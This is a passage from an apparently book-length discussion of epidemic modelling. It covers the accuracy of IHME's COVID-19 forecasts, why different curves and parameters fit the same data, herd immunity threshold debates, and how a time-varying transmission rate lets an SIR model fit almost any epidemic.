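*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared the model's forecasts for each state with the deaths that Johns Hopkins University recorded. A 95 per cent interval should contain the outcome 95 per cent of the time. For the four days from 30 March to 2 April, the next-day intervals contained the recorded count in 27, 33, 24 and 49 per cent of states. The intervals for 1 April became less accurate as the day approached, containing the count in 43 per cent of states three days ahead, 37 per cent two days ahead and 24 per cent one day ahead.

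Some of these misses probably came from uneven reporting. On 30 March, 47 per cent of states recorded fewer deaths than the lower limit, and the next day 51 per cent recorded more than the upper limit. This reversal suggests that many states were catching up on delayed reports. Such misses may not matter to someone who wants the underlying death rate, but an interval for daily reported deaths has to allow for reporting delays.

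IHME revised the model several times in April. The share of next-day outcomes that fell within its prediction intervals rose to between 74 and 100 per cent, mainly because the intervals had become much wider. Marchant and colleagues found no improvement in the central forecasts and doubted that intervals so wide could guide policy.

The revision of 17 April addressed the curve's symmetry. For states with at least 18 days of data, the team added together 13 bell curves, fitting a weight for each. Their peaks were two days apart, from 12 days before the estimated peak to 12 days after it. The sum could have a flat top and a slower decline. Findl and Suárez say this version tracked the national count much better in late April and early May, but Marchant and colleagues found that its next-day forecasts for the states were mostly too low for the rest of April. The last of the 13 curves peaks 12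 days after the estimated peak and then falls as fast as the others, so the revision could only delay the steep decline.

A preprint dated 26 April forecast 60,308 American deaths by the end of July, with a range from 34,063 to 140,381. The count passed 60,000 within days and exceeded the upper limit before the end of July. Lewis and Al Mannai (2021) use this failure in *Modeling Epidemics* to introduce a collection of papers on why epidemic models go wrong. IHME had made its forecasts conditional on every state adopting distancing measures and keeping them in place, and states began to reopen in May. The reopening explains some of the shortfall in the long forecasts, but not the next-day errors of March, because policy changes hardly ever affect the next day's deaths.

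In early May IHME switched to a hybrid model. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by members of the IHME team, describes its later form. A spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, is fitted to the deaths so far. An SEIR model then produces the forecast, with adjustments for government mandates, testing, mask use and the season. Because the forecast now came from a transmission model rather than the fitted curve, it could show deaths rising again if contacts increased. The first forecasts after the May update were still inaccurate. Marchant and colleagues found coverage of 45 per cent for the next day and 23 per cent three days ahead, mostly because the forecasts were too high.

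The same week, the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a chart of American COVID-19 deaths with a line labelled "cubic fit", which it presented as a way to visualise the data. The line fell almost to zero by mid-May, when more than a thousand Americans a day were still dying. A cubic has one term fewer than the quartic fitted to the five invented counts. Beyond the last data point, its t³ term soon dominates and turns a slight downward bend into a steep fall.

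### One past, two futures

Early data seldom show which curve shape is right, so choosing a more realistic one would not have solved IHME's problem. Suppose an outbreak has 100 cases at the start and then 111, 189, 273 and 327 new cases in successive five-day periods. The table compares these invented counts with the logistic curve and the Gompertz curve, K × exp(−e^(−r(t − m))). Each curve has three parameters, chosen so that it passes through the total case counts on days 0, 10 and 20.

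| | Recorded | Logistic (r = 0.161) | Gompertz (r = 0.0414) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases, days 1–5 | 111 | 108 | 115 |
| New cases, days 6–10 | 189 | 192 | 185 |
| New cases, days 11–15 | 273 | 283 | 263 |
| New cases, days 16–20 | 327 | 317 | 337 |
| New cases, days 21–25 | | 262 | 397 |
| New cases, days 26–30 | | 167 | 436 |
| Day of the peak (m) | | 17 | 34 |
| Final total (K) | | 1,600 | 5,970 |

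Neither curve misses a recorded count by more than about ten cases. Chance alone would make a count of 300 vary by about 17, so the data don't favour either curve. But on day 20 the logistic curve has passed its peak, while the Gompertz curve is two weeks from its own and ends with nearly four times as many cases. An interval calculated from either curve alone would exclude the other curve's forecast.

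Another five or ten days of data would distinguish between these two curves, but a hospital deciding on day 20 whether to order beds would have to act before then. Even with the extra data, other curves would fit just as well.

### Why turning points are hard to locate

An epidemic peaks when its growth rate reaches zero. Before that, a forecaster can only estimate how fast the growth rate is falling and extend the trend. Suppose infections are growing by 8 per cent a day, down from 10 per cent a week ago. If the growth rate keeps falling by two percentage points a week, infections will peak in four weeks at about three times today's level. But noisy counts may have put that estimate off by a point. If the true fall is three points a week, the peak will come in under three weeks at about twice today's level. If it is one point, the peak will come in eight weeks at about nine times today's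 level. Either error would make little difference to the forecast for tomorrow.

In 2020 Mario Castro, Saúl Ares and colleagues argued in the journal *PNAS* that nobody can locate the turning point of a growing epidemic precisely until it arrives. They added confinement to the SIR model, so that people could move out of reach of the virus and back again, and fitted it to the Spanish epidemic. In this model confinement stops the growth only if its strength exceeds a threshold. They could not tell from a slowdown in new infections during the growth phase when the peak would come or whether the measures had crossed the threshold. The problem persisted when they fitted the model to simulated data without errors, so better data would not solve it. Their model is mechanistic, so the difficulty also arises in methods other than fitting bell curves.

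Friedman and colleagues compared the predicted and actual dates of peak daily COVID-19 deaths for several international models, most of them SEIR models. The median error was 8 days for forecasts made a week before the peak and 29 days for those made eight weeks before. The predicted peaks tended to be about a week too early. The date of the peak is among the things hospitals most need to know, and a month's error is longer than many of the surges they were preparing for.

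### Where descriptive models work

Christopher Murray, IHME's director, defended curve-fitting by saying that it used what the new virus had already done. Mechanistic models in March 2020 needed values for transmission that nobody had measured well, and Murray complained that such models assumed people would carry on as normal until nearly everyone was infected. That had not happened in Wuhan. Findl and Suárez compare the early IHME model to Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move without explaining why. They argue that such a description is a form of understanding and can improve as its predictions fail. The comparison holds only while the epidemic keeps to the same pattern, and people, unlike planets, can respond to forecasts by changing how often they meet.

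Over a week or two, though, behaviour and immunity usually change little, and recent counts already reflect both. In *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell recommend descriptive models for short-term forecasts, as Holmdahl and Buckee do, because these models respond quickly to current data. Descriptive models also avoid a risk of mechanistic models, in which a small error in an assumption can grow exponentially. A forecaster can estimate a descriptive model's uncertainty from its past errors. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) bases each American county's interval on the largest percentage error of the previous five days, so intervals widen after poor forecasts. If that error was 10 per cent, a forecast of 200 cumulative deaths gets an interval of about 180 to 220.

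Borrowing a curve from elsewhere can also work. In December 2021, when the Omicron variant was spreading in Britain, it had already peaked in the South African province of Gauteng. Streicher and colleagues multiplied Gauteng's peak in deaths by 2.4 to allow for unrecorded deaths, and got a worst case equivalent to 295 deaths a day in England. The actual peak was 202, far below the official mechanistic projections. IHME had done much the same with Wuhan's curve, but the British estimate concerned the same variant under restrictions that did not change, and it gave only an upper limit for the peak. However, this is a single success, reported by the people who made the forecast.

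*Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth* (Kriston, 2020) fitted a five-parameter logistic curve to cumulative cases in 251 countries and regions up to 29 March 2020, then compared the forecasts with later counts. The model assumed that the curves of different regions were similar, so it used data from the other regions to improve estimates for those with few data. After two weeks, the forecast was more than three times the actual count in 7 per cent of regions and less than a third of it in 12 per cent. After two months, those shares had risen to about 20 and 29 per cent. Kriston calls the two-week accuracy very high, partly because forecasts and outcomes were almost perfectly correlated on a logarithmic scale. Such a correlation is easy to achieve when counts range from a handful to well over a hundred thousand, and hospitals cannot plan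 how many beds to order from a forecast that is wrong by a factor of three.

The largest errors depended on how well control measures had worked. At two months, the model overestimated cases fourfold in Austria and nearly threefold in Switzerland, after both countries had brought their first waves under control. In India and Bangladesh, where growth had hardly slowed, it underestimated cases by factors of nearly 50 and more than 400, respectively. Second waves cause similar errors. Lewis and Al Mannai mention a growth-curve model for Chile that predicted daily cases well in the short term but failed when a second wave came.

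The model makes no reference to control measures, but Kriston warns against reading its good forecasts as evidence that the measures were unnecessary. It forecast well where a region's measures had roughly the average effect, because the average curve already included that effect. For the same reason, it cannot compare policies. Given the same counts, it produces the same forecast whether a government plans to keep schools closed or reopen them next week.

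## Why different explanations fit the same epidemic

A mechanistic model, unlike a fitted curve, includes a reason for the epidemic to end. In the SIR model, infections fall because too few susceptible people remain. Other causes can produce the same curve, so a close match between the model and the counts does not show that the real epidemic ended for that reason.

### The Bombay plague

In their 1927 paper, Kermack and McKendrick compared the SIR model with weekly plague deaths in Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906. Their curve closely follows the rise and fall in deaths. In *The model of Kermack and McKendrick for the plague epidemic in Bombay*, Bacaër (2012) calls the graph the most reproduced figure in books on mathematical epidemiology.

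Earn, Park and Bolker (2024), in *Fitting Epidemic Models to Data*, retrace how the two men got there without a computer. They first treated deaths as removals, since at least 80 to 90 per cent of reported cases died. The SIR equations give no exact formula for removals over time, so they assumed that the epidemic removed only a small share of the population, much less than 1/R0. The deaths per week are then approximately

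dR/dt ≈ a sech²(ωt − φ),

where sech x is 2/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ), a is the weekly number of deaths at the peak, ω is half the early growth rate and φ/ω is the week of the peak. They set a at 890, ω at 0.2 and φ at 3.4, which puts the peak in week 17.

This formula is also the slope of a logistic curve with r = 2ω and K = 2a/ω, which here are 0.4 per week and 8,900 deaths. A purely descriptive model could have produced exactly the same line, so the close fit is evidence for the shape of the curve but not for any particular cause of it.

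The model's account of the epidemic is much less convincing once its parameters are worked out. The curve gives only three numbers, but the model has four unknowns: β, γ, and the numbers of susceptible and infectious people at the start. Earn and colleagues therefore assume that one person was infectious at the start. They also assume, like Bacaër, that the city had a million inhabitants. Kermack and McKendrick's curve then implies that people were infectious for only 1.8 days, that R0 was about 21 and that just 53,300 people were susceptible. About 95 per cent of the city would have been immune at the start, and the plague would have started to run out of susceptible people after fewer than 5,000 deaths. Bacaër calls the values that the model requires quite unrealistic.

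Other values fit equally well. If two people were infectious at the start instead of one, the same curve would imply an infectious period of 3.5 days and about 32,000 susceptible people. Earn and colleagues got almost the same curve when they fitted the full SIR equations by computer, so the approximation doesn't explain the problem.

Reports from the time point to another explanation, because they show that plague returned to Bombay in a regular seasonal pattern every year from 1897 until at least 1911. Bacaër built a seasonal model that includes the rats and fleas that carried the disease to people. He concludes that the 1906 epidemic ended because of the season, not a shortage of susceptible people. The two explanations lead to different expectations for the following year, because immunity would help protect the city from another epidemic, whereas the end of a plague season would not.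 Both explanations fit the deaths from a single season, so records from other years are needed to tell them apart.

### What early data can determine

The same difficulty arises in every new epidemic. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to one and the second SIR equation becomes

dI/dt = (β − γ)I.

Infections then grow exponentially at the rate r = β − γ. The early counts reveal this difference but not β or γ separately, and R0 is their ratio:

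R0 = β/γ = 1 + r/γ.

Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, doubling about every three and a half days. Each row of the table fits that growth perfectly.

| Infectious period | γ per day | β per day | R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Infectious at the peak | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 67% | 30% | 94% |
| 5 days | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 50% | 15% | 80% |
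| 2.5 days | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 33% | 6% | 58% |

More counts from the same phase would only make the estimate of the growth rate, r, more precise. To choose between the explanations, a modeller needs a different kind of data, such as contact-tracing records that show how long people remain infectious.

A model's parameters are identifiable if the data can single out one set of values for them. Chowell and Skums (2024), in *Investigating and forecasting infectious disease dynamics using epidemiological and molecular surveillance data*, distinguish two forms. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine its value, and practically identifiable if the real data, with their noise and gaps, can do so. During exponential growth, β and γ are not structurally identifiable, because only their difference affects the counts. Once the number of susceptible people falls enough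 to bend the curve, its exact shape depends on β and γ separately. Perfect data would then determine both, but real data may still be too noisy.

Ahmetolan, Bilge and colleagues (2020), in *What Can We Estimate From Fatality and Infectious Case Data*, fitted the SIR model to COVID-19 data from ten countries up to 18 April 2020. They tried a wide range of parameter values and kept every version that came within 5 per cent of the cumulative cases. About 3,000 versions passed for China alone. In each country the good fits lay along a line on which a higher R0 went with a longer infectious period. The fits clearly pointed to one part of that line only in China, where the first wave was over. They gave an R0 of about 3 and an infectious period of about nine days there.

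All the good fits for a given country still agreed fairly well on the date of the peak. Later data matched the predicted dates everywhere except the United States, as long as lockdowns stayed in place. Several of the epidemics had already peaked by mid-April, which made the dates easier to predict. Even a model that gets the date right may not show how infectious the virus is.

Adding biological detail often makes a model's parameters harder to identify from data. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* finds that even perfect case counts cannot determine the population size in an SEIR model with uneven mixing. *Assessment of Simulation-based Inference Methods for Stochastic Compartmental Models in Epidemiological Research* (2025) finds that many combinations of parameter values produce nearly indistinguishable epidemics in a ten-compartment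 model of two COVID-19 variants in Ethiopia. The team fixed one parameter and redefined others. This is a common remedy, but the remaining estimates then depend on the fixed value.

Software can check for such problems before anyone trusts a fit, but few modellers use it. Chowell and Skums searched the literature on epidemic models with estimated parameters and found that only about 5 per cent of recent papers dealt with identifiability.

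### The Oxford model of March 2020

In March 2020 José Lourenço, Sunetra Gupta and colleagues at the University of Oxford fitted an SIR model to the first fifteen days of COVID-19 deaths in Britain and in Italy. According to the university's summary, *New research stresses the urgent need for serologic testing* (2020), the deaths were equally compatible with a virus that had infected many people but endangered very few of them and with one that had infected few but endangered a larger share.

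Different explanations can fit the same deaths because the number of deaths is the number of infections multiplied by the fraction that are fatal. Suppose 100 people have died so far, about three weeks after they caught the virus. If one infection in 100 is fatal, about 10,000 people had been infected three weeks ago. With infections doubling every three and a half days, the total is now 640,000, about 1 per cent of the British population. If one infection in 5,000 is fatal, 500,000 people had been infected three weeks ago, and the same growth gives 32 million now, nearly half the population, though growth would slow somewhat before reaching that number. The same 100 deaths could therefore come from an epidemic that has barely begun or from one close to its peak.

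The highest estimate attracted the most attention. The Science Media Centre collected experts' reactions for journalists, including one from Paul Hunter of the University of East Anglia, who noted that, according to the model, up to 68 per cent of the British population might already have been exposed. Another expert objected that the paper "does substantially over-speculate" and that its only proper use was to argue for antibody surveys. The summary from the researchers' own university presents the need for such surveys as the key conclusion.

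The surveys were strong evidence against widespread infection. In June and July 2020 the REACT-2 study tested about 100,000 adults in England and estimated that 6 per cent had antibodies. Antibodies fade, and some infections leave few of them, but the tests would have had to miss nine out of ten past infections for the 68 per cent figure to be right. Later deaths were also evidence against widespread infection. In the version of the model with the most infections, only one person in a thousand was at risk of severe disease, or about 67,000 people in the whole country. Britain had recorded roughly 200,000 COVID-19 deaths by May 2023, according to the figures used in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024).

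In July 2020 the Oxford group proposed that some people might resist infection from the start, perhaps because of earlier exposure to common-cold coronaviruses. These people would have no antibodies to the new virus, but they would lower the herd immunity threshold. Immunity could therefore still be limiting the epidemic already, but this explanation no longer required most people to have caught the virus.

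### Immunity or changed behaviour

Antibody surveys were less decisive in a related dispute over why infections fell across Europe in the spring of 2020 while most people remained uninfected. The usual explanation was that people had fewer contacts, but Gomes, Ferreira and colleagues (2020) argued in *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2* that immunity could have a large effect much earlier than standard models allow.

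People differ in how easily they catch a virus and how often they are exposed to it. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, half are nine times as susceptible as the rest. By the time the virus has infected 200 of the more susceptible half, it has infected only about 28 of the others, so 23 per cent of the group have had the disease. Because most of them were from the more susceptible half, the reproduction number has fallen by 37 per cent instead of the 23 per cent that the SIR model predicts.

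Wood and colleagues set out the general mathematics. If susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of lopsided curves, the reproduction number without any change in behaviour is

Rt = R0 × S^λ, where λ = 1 + CV².

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of susceptibility divided by its mean. If people differ in their number of contacts instead, λ is 1 + 2CV². When everyone is alike, λ is 1 and the formula reduces to the SIR model's R0 × S. Setting Rt to 1 gives a herd immunity threshold of 1 − R0^(−1/λ).

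Wood and colleagues say the models behind British policy included differences between age groups, equivalent to a λ of about 1.2, but little other variation. They cite a later estimate of 2.9 by Gomes's group for England and Scotland, and estimates between 4.1 and 4.7 by other researchers for several American cities. The table shows what these values imply if R0 is 3.

| λ | Source of the value | Herd immunity threshold | Final size |
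|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone alike | 67% | 94% |
| 1.2 | Age differences in British policy models | 60% | 88% |
| 2.9 | Gomes's group, England and Scotland | 32% | 51% |
| 4.4 | Middle of the range for American cities | 22% | 37% |

Few epidemiologists doubt that differences between people can lower the herd immunity threshold, but they disagreed about how much. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, obtained a threshold of about 40 per cent by including differences in age and social activity. In July 2020 Aguas, King and colleagues, in *Herd immunity thresholds for SARS-CoV-2 estimated from unfolding epidemics*, fitted a model in which susceptibility varied between people to case counts from Belgium, England, Portugal and Spain, and estimated thresholds between 6 and 21 per cent. If they were right,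 some places might already have reached herd immunity.

Fox, Potu and colleagues (2020), in *The COVID-19 herd immunity threshold is not low*, replied that case counts could not support such an estimate. In the fitted model,

Rt = R0 × F × M,

where F is the fraction of transmission that remains after the effect of immunity and M is the fraction that remains after distancing, masks and other precautions. Given R0, the case counts determine the product of F and M but neither factor separately.

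For example, suppose R0 is 3, a fifth of the population has been infected and Rt is 0.8. If the herd immunity threshold is 20 per cent, immunity has lowered the reproduction number to 1, and precautions have cut transmission by another fifth. If the threshold is 67 per cent, immunity has lowered it only to 2.4, and precautions have cut transmission by two-thirds. Both explanations fit the present decline, but if everyone stopped taking precautions tomorrow, the reproduction number would be 1 under the first and 2.4 under the second.

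Fox and colleagues derived a formula for the values of M that would make any chosen threshold match the observed Rt. They used it to construct mitigation curves for thresholds from 20 to 70 per cent in all four countries. (A transmission rate that can vary freely from day to day gives a model the same freedom.)

Aguas and colleagues had obtained a single answer by assuming how precautions changed over time. In their model, precautions took 21 days to reach full strength, stayed there for 30 days, then faded over 120. They justified this pattern with data on people's movements. Because cases stayed low while precautions were assumed to be fading, only immunity could account for the low numbers in the model. Extending the fade to 150 or 180 days made little difference to their results.

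Fox and colleagues thought that school closures, masks and distancing had kept transmission down for much longer. They reran the model with the effect of these measures fading in line with an index of government policies, over periods ranging from 828 days in Belgium to 1,130 in England. The estimated threshold rose threefold in England, sixfold in Belgium and Spain and tenfold in Portugal. Across all the patterns they tried, the estimates ranged from about 5 to 85 per cent.

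The new estimates also depend on an assumption about behaviour, because a policy index does not measure whether people obey the policies. Fox and colleagues call their figures rough. Their rerun shows that the low estimates of the threshold came largely from the assumed timing of precautions, but it doesn't establish that the threshold is high.

In October 2020 the Great Barrington Declaration called for an end to restrictions on young, healthy people. Fox and colleagues believed that it relied on low herd immunity thresholds. They projected almost 650,000 deaths in the four countries if the virus spread relatively unimpeded, about five times as many as the original thresholds implied.

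### What later evidence decided

Low antibody levels fit both explanations. In Brazil, the epidemiologist Bernardo Horta told the news agency Agência FAPESP that a national survey agreed with projections from Gomes's model. In May 2020, the survey had found infection rates above 5 per cent in only a few cities. But antibody levels would also have been low if distancing had stopped the virus early.

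A return to normal contact was a better test, because the two explanations predict different outcomes. Fox and colleagues pointed to new waves across Europe and the United States in the autumn of 2020, and to places where more than half the population had caught the virus. With an R0 of 3 and a threshold of 20 per cent, even an outbreak without precautions should infect only about a third. Some of those places were prisons, where crowding may make R0 far higher, but the waves in whole countries are harder to dismiss. They came before vaccination and showed that immunity from the spring was not enough to prevent renewed growth.

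The Brazilian city of Manaus, whose first wave had seemed to match the SIR model's overshoot so well, was a more confusing test. Toledo (2021), in *Second wave of COVID-19 in Manaus rekindles debate on herd immunity*, reports that the city's cases fell for three months in mid-2020 even as shops and schools reopened. Gomes and others concluded that Manaus had reached the herd immunity threshold. A study of blood donors then estimated that 76 per cent of residents had been infected, enough for herd immunity even in the ordinary SIR model. Yet by January 2021 a second wave had overwhelmed the hospitals.

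The wave was therefore evidence against more than the low threshold. Either the donor study had overestimated past infections, or immunity had faded, or the virus had changed. Júlio Croda of the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation favoured the first explanation. He told Toledo that nearly all the new patients had never had the disease, and that private hospitals had filled up first because richer people had been able to isolate during the first wave. He thought precautions had ended that wave and relaxing them had allowed the second.

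Gomes's co-author Marcelo Urbano Ferreira replied that hospital admissions in Manaus were about halfway between his group's projection and a higher one from an Imperial College London model in which everyone was alike. He blamed fading antibodies, possible reinfection, more transmissible variants and poor information about how many people still followed the rules. These are reasonable explanations for a missed projection, but they also mean nobody could have relied on the low threshold when deciding whether to reopen. Later that year, Gomes complained in a letter, *Timeliness and obsolescence of herd immunity threshold estimates in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), that others had "hijacked" the concept early on and spread distorted versions of it.

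The second waves refuted the lowest thresholds but did not show that differences between people are unimportant. Wood and colleagues still consider it a serious mistake to leave these differences out, because including them always makes the predicted epidemic smaller. They argue that omitting an effect whose direction is known adds false precision to an estimate that is almost bound to be wrong. Including the effect requires a value for λ, though, and a value taken from epidemic curves depends on what the modeller assumes about behaviour. In *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023) say that variation in susceptibility is almost impossible to measure, and show that in a model it is equivalent to full immunity in a fixed share of the population. Even if immunity did slow an epidemic, modellers may be unable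 to tell from the curve whether people varied in susceptibility or some had been immune all along, as the Oxford group had suggested.

Data from smaller areas may help distinguish between explanations. In *Turbulent Epidemics* (2026), Müller, Lorke and colleagues, including Gomes, examined how much infections varied between German counties at different geographical scales during the winter wave of 2020–21, and whether the same places remained hot spots. Simulations in which everyone was equally susceptible and precautions lowered risk uniformly did not match the pattern well, because their hot spots moved around too much. The simulations that matched best combined local clusters of contacts with differences in both susceptibility and number of contacts.

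In those simulations the wave would have infected 20 to 35 per cent of the population if behaviour had not changed further. The ordinary SIR model gives about 51 per cent for the same starting reproduction number of 1.4. The actual figure was about 9 per cent, assuming that officials recorded one infection in three. On these estimates, differences between people explain part of the gap between the SIR figure and the actual one, and something else, such as further precautions, must explain the rest. The comparison is only qualitative, and Müller and colleagues cannot yet tell whether the differences existed from the start or arose because some places took more precautions than others.

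### The prediction-explanation fallacy

*The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024) describes a general form of this mistake, in which researchers treat a model designed to predict well as an explanation, without considering what its designers gave up to improve its predictions. The paper is about machine learning, with examples from neuroscience, and gives two main reasons for caution. Designers often make predictive models deliberately unrealistic to avoid overfitting, or so complex that nobody can interpret them. Several models may also predict equally well while suggesting contradictory explanations.

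The second reason applies to the SIR fits of April 2020, which agreed on the date of the peak but disagreed about R0. The mistake is especially tempting with mechanistic models because their parameters have biological names. An estimate labelled "infectious period" looks like a measurement of how long people are infectious, even when, as in Bombay, it is only the value that makes the curve fit. Del Giudice adds that a conclusion reached through the fallacy can still be true. A model that predicts well may also have the right explanation, but its predictions alone do not establish that.

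A model that allows several explanations can still be useful, because working out where they disagree shows which measurement would decide between them. The Oxford model showed the need for antibody surveys in this way, and the table of growth rates shows the need to measure the infectious period. Müller and colleagues mention studies of household transmission as a way to learn how much susceptibility varies. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) gives a way to calculate which measurements would help. For an SEIR model, it finds that tracking both infectious people and those still incubating the disease constrains the parameters most.

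Using a model this way requires reporting all the explanations that fit, not just the most striking one. It also takes time. Antibody tests had only just become available when the Oxford group called for surveys in late March 2020, and the British government had already ordered a lockdown.

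## When a model can fit any epidemic

Even when several models fit the same epidemic, each still rules out many other epidemics. An SIR model with constant β and γ, for instance, can produce only one peak, so two waves would count against it whatever the values of β and γ. Real epidemics often have several waves, so modellers commonly replace the constant β with a transmission rate β(t) that changes over time, as *Unifying Epidemic Models with Mixtures* (2022) explains. If nothing restricts how β(t) changes, the model can fit almost any epidemic, including invented ones, so a good fit is no longer evidence for it.

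### Working backwards from the curve

A modeller normally chooses β and calculates how many people are infectious each day. The calculation also works in reverse. Take any smooth curve for the infectious fraction I, and assume a recovery rate γ. Rearranging the second SIR equation gives the rate of new infections:

βSI = dI/dt + γI

The right side contains only γ and the chosen curve. Each new infection removes a susceptible person, so subtracting the running total of new infections from the starting value S(0) gives S at every later time. Then

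β(t) = (dI/dt + γI) / (SI).

An SIR model with this transmission rate reproduces the chosen curve exactly.

There are two exceptions. The model cannot fit a curve in which I falls faster than the rate γ, because I shrinks at that rate when there are no new infections, and a steeper fall would require a negative number of them. It also cannot fit a curve that requires more infections than there are susceptible people.

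Pollicott, Wang and Weiss (2009), in *Recovering the time-dependent transmission rate from infection data*, proved this result, called the proof "almost trivial" and warned of "a serious danger of over-fitting". In their version the modeller chooses a starting value for β instead of S; the simpler formula above follows a later rearrangement by the mathematician Karl Hadeler. Either way, the modeller is free to choose the starting value, so infinitely many transmission rates fit the same curve. Similar results hold for models with an incubation period, fading immunity, or births and deaths.

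Suppose half of the infectious people in a town of 10,000 recover each week. The invented counts below rise, fall, level off, triple and fall again. Each week's new infections equal the change in the number of infectious people plus the number who recovered.

| Week | Infectious at start of week | New infections | β if 9,900 are susceptible at first | β if 2,000 are susceptible at first | Rt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
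| 0 | 100 | 250 | 2.53 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 300 | 50 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 0.52 | 2.94 | 1 |
| 3 | 200 | 500 | 2.63 | 15.6 | 5 |
| 4 | 600 | 100 | 0.19 | 1.52 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 400 | | | | |

Both columns of β reproduce every count exactly, so the counts cannot show which is right. Transmission was only 4 per cent higher in week 3 than in week 0 if nearly everyone was susceptible at first, but 25 per cent higher if most people were already immune.

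Rt is the same in both cases, because S cancels out and leaves

Rt = 1 + (dI/dt)/(γI).

This is just the growth rate of the infectious population, rescaled by the assumed recovery rate, so it describes the curve without explaining it.

More complicated models are just as flexible. *Power-law population heterogeneity governs epidemic waves* infers β(t) from reported COVID-19 cases in an ordinary SIR model and in one where people differ in susceptibility. Both models can fit the reported cases, which is the same difficulty that Fox and colleagues found in estimates of the herd immunity threshold.

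### What the model still rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some possible observations. An SIR model with a free β(t) barely meets this condition. In the example, at least 300 people had to be infectious in week 5, because half of the 600 from week 4 would still have been infectious. This minimum comes from the assumed recovery rate, not how infection spreads. A modeller who also fitted the recovery rate could lower the minimum, for example to 180 if 70 per cent recovered each week.

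The model is even less useful for forecasting. If 8,900 people are still susceptible in week 5, the model allows any number of infectious people between 200 and 9,100 a week later. A narrower forecast requires an assumption about how β will change.

The data scientist Richard Vale made a forecast that could fail. On the theory that technology companies were laying off staff because other companies were, he modelled the layoffs as an epidemic and forecast in May 2023 that they would return to normal by the end of January 2024. They hardly fell. Vale, in *All models are useless, but some are wrong*, concluded that contagion was not the cause, unless it was of a kind that the model could not represent. With a free β(t), an epidemic model could have matched the actual layoffs afterwards, and the contagion theory would have appeared to survive. (Conditional projections can escape refutation in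 a different way, because their assumptions may never come true.)

### How flexibility hides errors

Modellers rarely leave β(t) completely free. A common compromise is a random walk, in which β changes by a small random step each day and the data determine the typical size of the steps. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (Funk, Camacho and colleagues, 2019) describes an SEIR model of this kind used during the Ebola epidemic in the Western Area of Sierra Leone. The team let β vary because they had no data on how behaviour and control measures were changing.

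The model fit the weekly cases closely. Its reproduction number fell from 2.9 in August 2014 to 0.3 the following February. Too few people had caught Ebola for immunity to matter, so the falling transmission rate, β, accounted for the entire decline, but nothing in the model explained why β fell.

The team also fitted an SEIR model with a constant transmission rate, which missed the downturn and so was visibly wrong. The flexible model could have hidden other structural faults, because β(t) could absorb the errors they caused. Funk and colleagues warn that its flexibility "might mask underlying misspecifications".

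The forecasts were a harder test, since they required an assumption about future transmission. They revealed a weakness that the fit to past cases had not. The best of 16 versions held β at its latest value. Its stated uncertainty was consistent with the outcomes one and two weeks ahead, but not four weeks ahead. Transmission kept falling, so the forecasts tended to be too high. Three weeks ahead, the central forecast missed by 93 cases on average, compared with 71 for a simple model that assumed no change in the weekly count.

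Jacco Wallinga and Peter Teunis devised an even more flexible way to estimate Rt, which gives each day its own reproduction number. It shares each new case out among the earlier ones, based on the usual time between one person falling ill and someone they infected falling ill. If that gap were always exactly three days, 10 cases on Monday and 25 on Thursday would give Monday's patients a reproduction number of 2.5. Multiplying 10 by 2.5 gives exactly Thursday's count, whatever caused the rise.

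White and Pagano (2008), in *Transmissibility of the Influenza Virus in the 1918 Pandemic*, found that this method overfits and "essentially traces the epidemic curve", shifted by the average gap between cases. In Frederick, Maryland, its estimate of Rt started at 1.35, reached 5.76 on day 24 and was back near 1 by day 70. They proposed a more restricted method in which Rt must follow a logistic curve from one level to another. For Frederick, this curve fell from 1.82 to 0.82.

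They compared the two methods on outbreaks aboard two troop ships and in five Maryland communities. The day-by-day method fitted better in six of the seven outbreaks. But when they used the estimates from one outbreak to predict others, the restricted method did better in five of the seven comparisons. They blamed the two exceptions on missing early cases and on a logistic curve that may not have suited the data. The test was rough, because Rt need not follow the same course in different places, but unlike goodness of fit, it penalised overfitting.

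A model can also become less testable gradually. In *Fractional Order or False Memory*, Hossain and Alam (2026) studied SIR models in which the epidemic's whole past affects its present course. A parameter called the order sets the strength of this "memory", and an order of one gives the ordinary SIR model. Hossain and Alam proved that if the transmission rate β can take a different value every day, the model fits the data exactly at every permitted order.

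They then simulated 20 epidemics with an order of 0.9 and fitted models with the wrong order, 0.8. The table shows the strength of the evidence against the wrong order, measured as twice the difference in log-likelihood between it and the best-fitting order.

| Number of values β could take over 120 days | Median evidence against the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,273 |
| 2 | 1,005 |
| 4 | 306 |
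| 8 | 120 |

Even the last figure would be decisive in practice if the model were otherwise correct. But the simulations had no more noise than independent random counts would produce, and real case counts are usually noisier. Hossain and Alam found that extra noise made the order much harder to identify.

### Repairing a model after a missed peak

Suppose a model with an R0 of 2.5 predicts that infections will rise until 60 per cent of the population have been infected, but they peak when only 1 per cent have been. The modeller concludes that people became frightened and cut their contacts, and adds a behaviour term to the model.

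One way to revise the model is to let β fall by whatever amount is needed to fit the counts. The revised model then matches the peak, but it rules out less than the original did, because it would have matched a peak at 5 per cent just as well.

Another way is to tie transmission to something that people might react to, such as deaths:

β = β0 / (1 + kD)

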